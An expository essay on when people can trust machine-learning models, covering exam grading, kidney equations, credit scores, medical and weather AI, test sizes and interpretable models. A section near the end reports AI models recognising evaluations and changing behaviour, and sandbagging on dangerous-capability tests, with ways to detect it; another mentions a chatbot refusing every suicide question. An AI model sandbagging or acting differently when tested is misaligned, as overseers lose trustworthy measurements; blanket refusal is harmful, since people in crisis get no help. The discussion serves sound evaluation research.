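Suppose no chemistry student at the school had received an A* in recent years, and this year's group was no stronger. The predicted share of A*s would be zero, so even an outstanding, top-ranked student would be very unlikely to get one. If 10% of earlier students had failed, the two lowest-ranked students in a class of 20 could expect to fail, even if their teacher thought both would pass comfortably. A later adjustment to the national grade boundaries could move some students, but it wasn't based on their individual work.

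Ofqual had promised each student their most likely grade, but its formula predicted how many students at each school would get each grade. Those numbers could be accurate even if many students got the wrong grade.

It also treated small classes differently, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. Students in the smallest classes kept their teachers' grades, which were generally higher. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students benefited more.

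The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had submitted. Students and teachers noticed at once, and students protested in the streets. They could see that something was wrong without the formula, though the formula helped them show why a particular student had lost a grade. Members of Parliament had asked Ofqual in July to publish the model, but Ofqual didn't release the details until results day, too late for outsiders to find the problem before students got their grades.

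Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* says the standardisation process "did not command public confidence". The government and Ofqual abandoned the process four days after the results came out. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) describes the replacement, which gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. This stopped the model from lowering anyone's grade, but it meant giving up the aim of keeping national results steady. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020.

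### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys are working from the amount of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. Healthy kidneys filter it out, so a high level suggests that they are failing. An equation converts the level into an estimated filtration rate, measured in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. The equation that many American laboratories adopted after 2009 simplifies, for a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, to:

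rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, this gives a rate of 18.6 if he isn't Black and 21.5 if he is. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the rate falls to 20. The man would therefore qualify if he isn't Black, but would have to wait until his kidneys got worse if he is.

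The multiplier was visible in the published equation, and an earlier equation from 1999 had a similar one. The researchers included it because Black participants in their studies had, on average, higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Many doctors attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak. The equation applied the average difference to every Black patient, whatever their build or ancestry, and did not specify whether to apply it to someone with one Black parent.

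Medical students and some kidney specialists, including Vanessa Grubbs in San Francisco, pressed hospitals to stop using the race multiplier. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2017. By then, doctors had been able to see the multiplier in these equations for nearly two decades, but most hadn't questioned it because they accepted it as a biological fact.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that uses creatinine, age and sex but not race. It gives 19.7 for both men in the example. The American transplant network later required hospitals to use calculations without race, and to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the old multiplier.

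Removing race from the equation left its error for Black patients about as large but reversed the direction, and it increased the error for others. When Inker and colleagues published the new equation in 2021, they compared both versions with directly measured kidney function. The old one typically overestimated the rate by 3.7 in Black patients and by 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Doctors using the new equation would therefore be more likely to treat Black patients too early than too late. People had to decide which error was worse, because that can't be worked out from the equation.

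Better information about the patient did more to improve accuracy. Equations that used both creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C, estimated the kidneys' filtration rate more accurately without using race. The task force recommended wider use of the cystatin C test.

### Credit scores that borrowers can raise

A model can also stop working because people know what raises their scores. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, FICO chose logistic regression for its credit scores partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers know that the factors include their debt ratio, late payments, the average age of their accounts and how many accounts are in good standing.

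A borrower who gets a higher credit limit uses a smaller share of their available credit, and so looks safer without being any better able to repay. Opening new accounts can have a similar effect. Lipton notes that FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores, and that both companies have suggested ways to improve them.

To see how this could damage a model, suppose 100 borrowers use little of their credit and 5 of them default, while another 100 use a lot and 20 default. If half of the heavy users get their limits raised and remain just as likely to default, they add 50 people and about 10 defaults to the group that looks safe. That group's default rate doubles, from 5% to about 10% (15 of 150). The lender's old test results would not show this change.

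Lipton says that gaming may make the scores less predictive, but does not measure how much it has. A borrower who starts paying bills on time will usually raise their score and also become a safer customer. Gaming is a danger when people can change a factor without changing their ability to repay. A lender could look for such factors before publishing the ones it uses, and later check whether newly improved scores predict repayment as well as older ones. Hiding every factor would make gaming harder, but honest applicants could not find out why they were refused.

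### Four kinds of fault

These cases involve four kinds of fault, and finding each kind takes different knowledge.

| Fault | Example | What someone reading the model can see | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Exam grades predicted from a school's past results | How the model produces its answer | A clear statement of the decision it is for |
| Misleading data | Normal heart rates recorded as zero | A strangely shaped graph | Knowledge of how people collected the data |
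| Causal misreading | Blood-pressure medicine that seems to raise risk | A correct association | A trial or a causal analysis |
| Gaming | Credit limits raised to improve a score | Which factors people can change | Repayment records from after people learned the factors |

One case can involve several faults. The pneumonia models had the wrong target for deciding whom to admit, and a doctor who concluded from them that asthma protects people would also have mistaken a correlation for a cause. The kidney equations used a crude category in place of whatever raised creatinine, and doctors then mistook the average difference for a biological fact.

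Transparency makes some of these faults easier to notice and others more likely. A wrong target or misleading data can spoil an opaque model just as easily, but people are more likely to notice the problem in a model they can read. When people can see a model's weights, they have more opportunities to mistake them for causal effects. Gaming also becomes easier when people know the factors, so a lender that publishes them may have to keep checking whether they still predict repayment.

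## Accurate models that are trusted without being understood

Anyone can read the kidney equations, but only direct measurements of patients' kidneys showed how wrong the equations were. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that trust in a medical model should rest on this kind of measurement, and that doctors shouldn't turn down an accurate model because nobody can explain it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, arguing that seeing inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it.

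### London's argument

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know which forces and materials matter and can calculate how a design will behave. People expect the same of medicine, where knowledge of causes is much less complete.

The first premise is that medicine already relies on treatments because of their results, even when no one knows how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

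The second premise is that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol, a form of vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements got more cancer and died more often than those who weren't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most had a respectable theory behind them.

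London adds that doctors' judgement is often opaque. A doctor who decides whether a trial's result applies to an older patient with two other diseases may not be able to say what the decision is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), London points to decades of research by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, in which simple algorithms often outperformed clinicians at particular diagnoses and predictions. That research gives good reason to trust tests over intuition, but not to prefer an opaque model to a readable one, since the algorithms were simple.

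The last premise is that lower accuracy hurts people, because a less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for further tests. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that a simpler model brings benefits that make up for the harm.

London proposes that regulators treat a model much as they treat a drug, approving it for stated uses. Developers would test it for each use on several datasets, look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, and compare it with usual care in a trial that measures patient outcomes. They would keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the asthma rule was a problem because doctors might have used it for a decision that nobody had tested it on.

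The premises show that trust in something nobody understands can be warranted if it has a good record, but not that understanding is worthless. The surgeons' mistake was to trust a theory without testing it, and a hospital that both examines how a model works and tests it doesn't repeat that mistake. The comparison with drugs is also too favorable to models, because a model needs more retesting than a drug. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on the local scanners, records and habits of treatment.

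### From right answers to better care

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) base their main reply to London on the difference between drug trials, which usually measure what happens to patients, and most tests of models, which measure accuracy. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it, so a more accurate model can do less good than a less accurate one.

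Suppose 100 patients have a disease that their doctors would otherwise miss. An opaque model flags 90 of them, but the doctors act on only 60% of its warnings, so they treat 54 patients. A readable model flags 80, and the doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so they treat 64. These figures are invented, and others would favour the opaque model. But we can't tell which model is better for patients just from how many cases each one flags.

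Hatherley and colleagues have some evidence that opacity lowers the second percentage. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, and even when following it would give better results. Studies find this most often among experts in the field, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and where the algorithm seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews with pathologists. Some wanted an AI tool to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for them to judge, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate.

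They argue that even if doctors' preference for readable models is a prejudice, designers have a reason to give in to it, because a tool that doctors ignore helps nobody. This is their weakest step, because a prejudice can fade with experience or training, and most of the British clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not particularly want to understand a tool if its accuracy was guaranteed.

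The two sides are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. Hatherley and colleagues call the comparison with unexplained drugs a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, and they accept that such systems could substantially benefit medicine. London asks for trials that measure patient outcomes. The two sides disagree about what a hospital should do before anyone has run such a trial. London thinks it should choose the more accurate model unless someone can show a reason not to. Hatherley and colleagues think it will often be uncertain which model would do more good, and that neither opaque nor interpretable models deserve a blanket preference.

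### The Swedish mammography trial

In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI had benefited patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of benefit. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

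The researchers then followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. They call these interval cancers because doctors diagnose them between screenings.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

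The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The margins of error for the two percentages overlap slightly, but the difference is statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The share of cancers found at screening can rise just because radiologists find more cancers, including some that would never have made the woman ill. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that the extra detections mattered. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a drop of 12%, but chance could easily account for the difference, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did,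 but it has not shown whether fewer women will die.

The trial meets most of London's criteria. It compared a stated use of the software with usual care, in ordinary practice, and measured an outcome that matters to patients. Nobody needed to know how the software arrived at a risk score. But a radiologist still read every scan, and could look at each marked area and disagree. The evidence therefore supports trusting radiologists who work with this software much more strongly than it supports trusting software working alone.

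*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists and for both. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. The researchers judged both to be no worse than the usual method. A Korean study, in a programme where a single radiologist reads each scan, found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review averages the results of the three studies but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. This is consistent with London's argument that a good result justifies using a model only in the way it was tested.

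### Weather forecasts without the physics

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for its member states. Its long-standing system, the IFS, forecasts by solving the equations of physics, starting from the present state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the centre began running a second system alongside it, the AIFS, which learned from past weather and was not given the equations. One version of the AIFS produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #185*, this version has 229 million parameters and was trained on data going back to 1979.

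Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AIFS has beaten the IFS on most measures, with errors typically 5% to 15% lower in forecasts several days ahead. For rain and snow, the gain amounts to an extra half day to a day of notice. That is a large gain in this field, where better observations, physics and computers together usually add about a day per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026).

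The AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the IFS but tends to underestimate their strength. A coastal authority would have good reason to use it to decide which towns lie in a storm's path, and to use another source for wind speed. The authority could learn this from a record of past forecasts, broken down by task, without knowing anything about the model's 229 million parameters.

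Forecasters who use the opaque AIFS still rely on other systems that meteorologists understand. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the IFS as indispensable for fine detail, since it works on a 9 km grid and the AIFS on a 31 km one. The AIFS also needs a starting picture of the atmosphere, and ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that such models still get it from conventional methods of combining observations.

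Weather predictions are also unusually easy to test. The actual weather is observed within days, in thousands of places, whatever the forecast was, and the forecast doesn't change it. Banks and hospitals often lack these advantages, because acting on a prediction can hide or change the outcome. The Swedish researchers needed two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A new weather model can build a comparable record much faster. Haiden and Chevallier report that representatives of the member states welcomed the centre's published results as helping users build trust.

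### Shen's case for running a model instead of reading it

London argues from medicine. Shen makes a general claim about AI systems, starting from the idea of a contract that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. In Shen's version a contract has three parts: the kinds of case the model will meet, the tasks on which people will measure it, and a rule for deciding whether the measurements count as success. In slightly simplified notation, the degree of trust that a model deserves is

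P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Here f is the model, T is the set of tasks and D is the distribution of cases. S is the rule, which gives 1 if the model satisfies the contract and 0 otherwise. B is the evidence about how the model behaves. The expression is the probability that the model will satisfy the contract, given that evidence. Shen calls the probability subjective, so two people with different evidence or expectations can reasonably reach different figures.

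Suppose a clinic wants a model that is wrong about no more than 5% of its patients. For simplicity, assume the model is either good, with a 2% error rate, or bad, with a 10% error rate, and that the clinic thinks the two equally likely. The clinic tests the model on 100 of its own patients and finds 3 errors. A good model is about 31 times as likely as a bad one to produce that result, so the probability that the model meets the clinic's requirement rises from 50% to 97%. Shen advises people to start out pessimistic, because models often learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. If the clinic had started with only a 20% chance that the model was good, the same test would have raised it to 89%.

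Shen calls each item of evidence a behaviour certificate, which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. Running the model on new cases produces certificates, and so can knowing its design. For example, a model with a built-in physics engine will make decisions consistent with that engine's physics. Looking inside the model can also produce certificates. Researchers found that one image classifier relied on spoons to identify chocolate sauce, so it will probably miss sauce with no spoon nearby. Shen therefore treats interpretability as only one of several ways to learn how a model behaves.

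The main argument distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, a person doesn't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at level 3, they can also see how it works. Shen reasons that because a contract concerns only what the model does, someone at level 2 can measure everything the contract mentions. They can therefore judge whether to trust the model without seeing how it works.

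Shen also argues that seeing inside a model is not enough without running it. Programmers may trust a few lines of code after reading them, but they test a long program. Scientists don't accept a drug or a theory on argument alone. Theoretical computer scientists have proved that inspection can't answer some questions about some programs.

Level 2 is sufficient almost by definition, because Shen defines a contract as something a computer could check from the model's behaviour. In practice, checking also requires the right cases, with known outcomes. The hospitals in Indiana could have run the pneumonia network on as many X-rays as they liked, but Zech and colleagues had few pneumonia cases there to score it on. Shen acknowledges that testing a model enough to trust it may take enormous effort.

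Shen claims that level 2 is necessary only for "many real problems", which is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and accepts that reading can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. Anyone who can read the Florida rule list can also run it in their head, so the two levels are hardly distinct for that model. Many people also trust devices that they can't run at will. Shen's examples include heart patients who gradually learn to trust a pacemaker, but these patients can't test the device on many hearts and rely on somebody else having done so. It is more defensible to claim that someone has to run the model, and that everyone else needs a reason to believe the person who did.

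### Conditions that haven't happened before

The most familiar objection to relying on tests is distribution shift, because a contract covers future cases and testers have only past ones. Shen responds by distinguishing estimation, where people measure the model on the kind of cases it will be used on, from inference, where they have to reason from other kinds of cases. Inference is less certain, but it may be the only option under distribution shift.

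Record-breaking weather is a good test of the objection. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* explains why learned models might do badly on it. Training usually rewards a low average error, so a model can score well even if it forecasts rare events poorly. Record-breaking events also fall outside the range of the training data. Physics-based models have weaknesses too, but their equations apply in the same way to record-breaking and ordinary weather.

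*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two early studies. In one, AI models predicted record heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models. In the other, they did slightly better than physics-based models on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Both results could be right, because events in the top 5% are rare but do occur in the training data.

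Later comparisons contradicted the first study. *Beyond the record* (2026) tested AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one, and found that they beat even leading physics-based systems on most variables, including when conditions exceeded local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the same for record heat on land, though it doesn't rule out that the models have some trouble beyond their training data. The form of the forecast probably explains part of the difference. A model that gives a single forecast and is scored on squared error does best by predicting near the middle of the possible outcomes, while a set of forecasts can include the extremes.

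This episode supports Shen's view. People who reasoned from how the models learn had sensible reasons to expect failure, and only testing showed that they were at least partly wrong. But the studies tested only records that had already been broken. A record temperature in one town may be normal in another, so the models may have been trained on similar weather from elsewhere. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a climate with no precedent anywhere.

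Testing is more useful once a shift has begun, provided someone keeps testing. Representatives of ECMWF's member states noticed that the AIFS and several similar systems had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. ECMWF put a new version into operation in May 2026.

### Failures too rare to find

A test can also come back clean because it was too small. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

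(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. A tester would need about three million tests without a failure to be equally confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

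Even these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten scans of the same patient don't count as ten independent tests. The limit is also much looser for small groups. If 1% of patients have a rare condition, 3,000 tests will include about 30 of them, and even if the model makes no errors on those 30, its failure rate in that group could still be nearly 10%.

The number of women a trial needs can quickly become impractical. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 in each group, but it couldn't settle whether AI had reduced interval cancers because there were fewer than two per 1,000 women.

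Shen's most important concession is that someone who understands a model can think of inputs that would probably break it, and so can find a weakness with little or no data. Shen considers this especially useful for finding faults. One clearly wrong rule is enough to show that a model will fail on the cases the rule covers, whereas dozens of reassuring discoveries don't establish that it will work. A hospital worried about a rare and deadly mistake may do better to spend a week reading what it can of the model than running another thousand ordinary cases. It would still need to run the suspect cases to find out whether the model gets them wrong.

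### Goals nobody has written down

Shen's formula needs a success rule that a computer can apply, and some goals have no ready-made one. Shen knows that ethical principles are hard to express this way and that other researchers favour interpretability for that reason, but would rather people put the effort into defining what they want.

A poor definition can be worse than none, because it produces a score that people believe. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from the AI company Anthropic. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would give no help to a person in crisis. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. This better metric supports Shen's advice, but it came from thinking about what the person asking needed, and more runs of the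 original test would never have led anyone to it.

Shen grants that understanding a model can help at this stage. A person who sees how a model works may conclude that it is unfair and only later identify which definition of fairness it violates. Shen warns against making a habit of this, since people should decide what they want from a model before they build it. Still, the concession limits the claim that level 2 is sufficient. Running a model can't show whether it meets a contract that nobody can yet state. Understanding how the model works doesn't guarantee an answer either, because an impression of unfairness that nobody can define is difficult to check or act on.

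In some cases even a perfectly accurate model is not enough, because giving reasons is part of the goal. Shen mentions the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that refuses credit to identify the main factors behind the decision.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

The other objections do not question the assumption that a model treats a test case as it would treat the same case in real use. This is certainly true of the Mayo equation, and it is a safe assumption for most models that predict a single outcome. It is less safe for large language models, which can detect signs that a text comes from a test.

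Shen stresses that a model is a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input. A model can still behave differently under test because the test input contains something that marks it as a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy set of files. In Shen's terms this is a distribution shift, but it is hard to correct because testers may not know which details make the difference and so can't remove them.

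Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company also considered whether a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone has instructed it to or because a low score makes its release more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

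Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's system card, Anthropic's account of its safety tests, on one way to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew 1,000 records at random from its tests of dangerous abilities and had a model search them for refusals and signs of sandbagging. As Mowshowitz describes the company's rationale, a model that was sandbagging might not always mention it in its visible reasoning, but was unlikely never to do so. He doubts that this will hold for more capable models, which is when it would matter most.

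A check like this already goes beyond inputs and outputs, because it involves reading the steps a model wrote on the way to its answer. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who went further, examining a network's internal activity and detecting deception that output tests missed. Such findings are the best argument for level 3 access. If a model may behave differently in use than under test, more tests of the same kind add little, but evidence from inside the model could help show whether its behaviour differs. The available tools are still far from giving a complete answer.

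METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

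In Shen's terms, METR thought the contract would probably hold because the models couldn't do enough damage to break it. This is a reasonable ground for trust, but the evidence that a model lacks some ability comes partly from tests that it might fail on purpose, and the argument weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger of AI speeding up AI research, this time with access to much more of the company's private data. It again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

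## Whether understanding a model costs accuracy

People often argue that insisting on explanations leads to avoidable deaths by imagining a patient who must choose between a human surgeon who explains everything and a machine that explains nothing but kills fewer patients. *The AI doctor will see you now* includes an early example of a similar choice, quoting David Levy, an expert on chess-playing computers, from a 2012 article in The Guardian. Levy asked whether people would rather get a diagnosis from a human doctor who is right 80% of the time or from a computer that is right 95% of the time. The doctor would make 15 more mistakes per 100 patients, which is hard to justify just so that patients can talk to a person.

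### What the story assumes

The patient in the story has only two options. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice between them "moot" once someone builds a robotic surgeon whose reasoning people can follow. This does not help a patient who needs an operation this week and must take what the hospital offers. It matters more to the hospital deciding what to buy and the company deciding what to build, because they may be able to choose that third kind of surgeon.

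The story also compares a person with a machine, rather than a transparent model with an opaque one. The reasons a surgeon gives are a post-hoc explanation, and nobody can inspect the judgement behind them.

The patient is also assumed to know both success rates. Rudin and colleagues mention a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose a model ranks every easy pair of cases correctly but only 60% of the hard pairs. If half the pairs in the test are easy, the AUC is 0.80, although the clinic only needs help with the hard ones.

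Finally, the accuracy rates have to apply to the particular patient. If one patient in 20 is a rare case, a computer that is right in 98% of common cases and 38% of rare ones is right 95% of the time overall. But a patient with a rare condition would do better with a doctor who is right 80% of the time for all patients, common or rare. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that in health care you need to know whether the model even applies to your patient.

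If all three assumptions hold, the machine is the better choice for most people, and London's warning against preferring simpler models fully applies. How often the assumptions hold outside the story depends largely on whether a readable model could perform as well as the opaque one.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. Rudin argues that after some preparation of the data, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex methods, such as neural networks, and simple ones, such as logistic regression or rule lists.

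The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin reports that the short Florida rule list, which uses only age, sex and the number of past offences, is just as accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and the people who enter them make typing errors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) and about 3% with three.

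Rudin's second argument comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and processing the data again. This cycle produced their most accurate models, which were simple. On this view, being able to interpret a model can help make it more accurate, but running every method once on the same data would not reveal this benefit.

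The third argument explains why a good simple model should exist at all. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that, for many problems, a multitude of different models have close to the lowest achievable error. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin and colleagues cite work showing that when the set is large, it is more likely to include a model that people can understand. The learner can then search for one by minimising

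average error + C × complexity

For a decision tree, complexity can be the number of leaves, the points where branches end in a prediction. If C is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes more than one error per 100 past cases.

A simple model's accuracy depends partly on the quality of the search used to find it. On a standard test problem, a method from 1984 that never goes back to fix a bad split produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. A modern method that optimises the whole tree produced one with nine leaves that classified 73.1% correctly. A comparison that uses the old method to represent simple models will understate how well they can perform.

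A large Rashomon set makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin and colleagues list measuring the set as an unsolved problem. Often the practical way to find out whether such a model exists is to try to build it. They also concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (using few features or rules), particularly for very small models. This doesn't contradict their position, because they define interpretability more broadly than sparsity. But a doctor who wants a model short enough to memorise may well have to give up some accuracy.

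### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark for tabular data, meaning data laid out like a spreadsheet. It rates methods with the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the higher-rated method's expected share of wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

On the scale described in *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points. A random forest is an opaque combination of many decision trees. A model that scores 400 points higher than another wins about 91% of the time.

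Because Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, the benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. The last column below shows what that average would mean on a dataset where the best method had an AUC of 0.90, if error is 1 minus AUC. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model made of graphs, like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia.

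| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% | 0.893 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,236 | 15.0% | 0.882 |
| Linear model, tuned | 882 | 31.4% | 0.854 |

By the formula, the leading network would beat the EBM in about 87% of contests and the linear model in 98%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that simple models usually match opaque ones, at least for linear models, the simplest kind. The EBM does much better. It would beat the default random forest about 80% of the time, and on average it trails the leader by only a small absolute margin.

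The opaque methods have since improved. Tabular foundation models top the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 51 datasets. These are large networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. The top model is rated 1,957. Ratings depend on which methods are included, so they aren't directly comparable across years, but the opaque methods' lead over readable models has probably grown.

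A smaller study, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), found a similar gap. An opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the same outcomes. The researchers describe this difference as a real loss of accuracy.

Other results are closer to what Rudin predicted. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which matched the standard opaque methods on some datasets and fell slightly behind on others. The pneumonia graphs also had a slightly higher AUC than two opaque methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for a formula were clearly better than linear models at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no predictions, the results of most methods overlapped, and the features of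 a dataset did little to indicate which method would do best. The study didn't include opaque models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. It does suggest that a hospital that has tried only one simple method, with poor results, may do better with another.

The additive models that come closest to opaque models in accuracy may also be harder to read than people assume. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs an EBM learns for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts each of these graphs to a single smooth hump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with them. Some of the accuracy of models considered interpretable may therefore come from parts that people can't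 interpret.

Rudin is right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim by Rudin and colleagues that interpretable models have not proved less accurate even on fixed datasets. A good additive model now typically seems to lose one or two hundredths of AUC, though the loss varies widely between datasets. The pneumonia network lost much more than that when it was moved to Indiana. If reading a model helped a hospital prevent even part of such a loss, the readable model would be more accurate in use. The New York project suggests that this can happen, but it is a single project described by a member of its team, and no leaderboard tests whether reading a model prevents such losses.

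*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving to additive models and then to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. The developer then knows how much accuracy a less intelligible model adds on the problem at hand and doesn't have to guess from an average across problems.

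### Images, text and speech

The argument for simple models depends on each feature being meaningful on its own. A single pixel of a scan or instant of a recording means almost nothing, and Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such raw data. They maintain that these networks can be interpretable without losing accuracy, but they use "interpretable" in a different sense. A person can't follow the network's whole calculation, as they could with a rule list, but may be able to see which parts of an image the network compared with which earlier examples.

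In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two standards of interpretability for medical models. Strong interpretability by design means using a simple model, such as a regression or a decision tree, while moderate interpretability means building understandable parts into a deep network. Grote defends the moderate standard and thinks simple models are unlikely to be an equal substitute for deep networks that perform extremely well, as many do on medical images.

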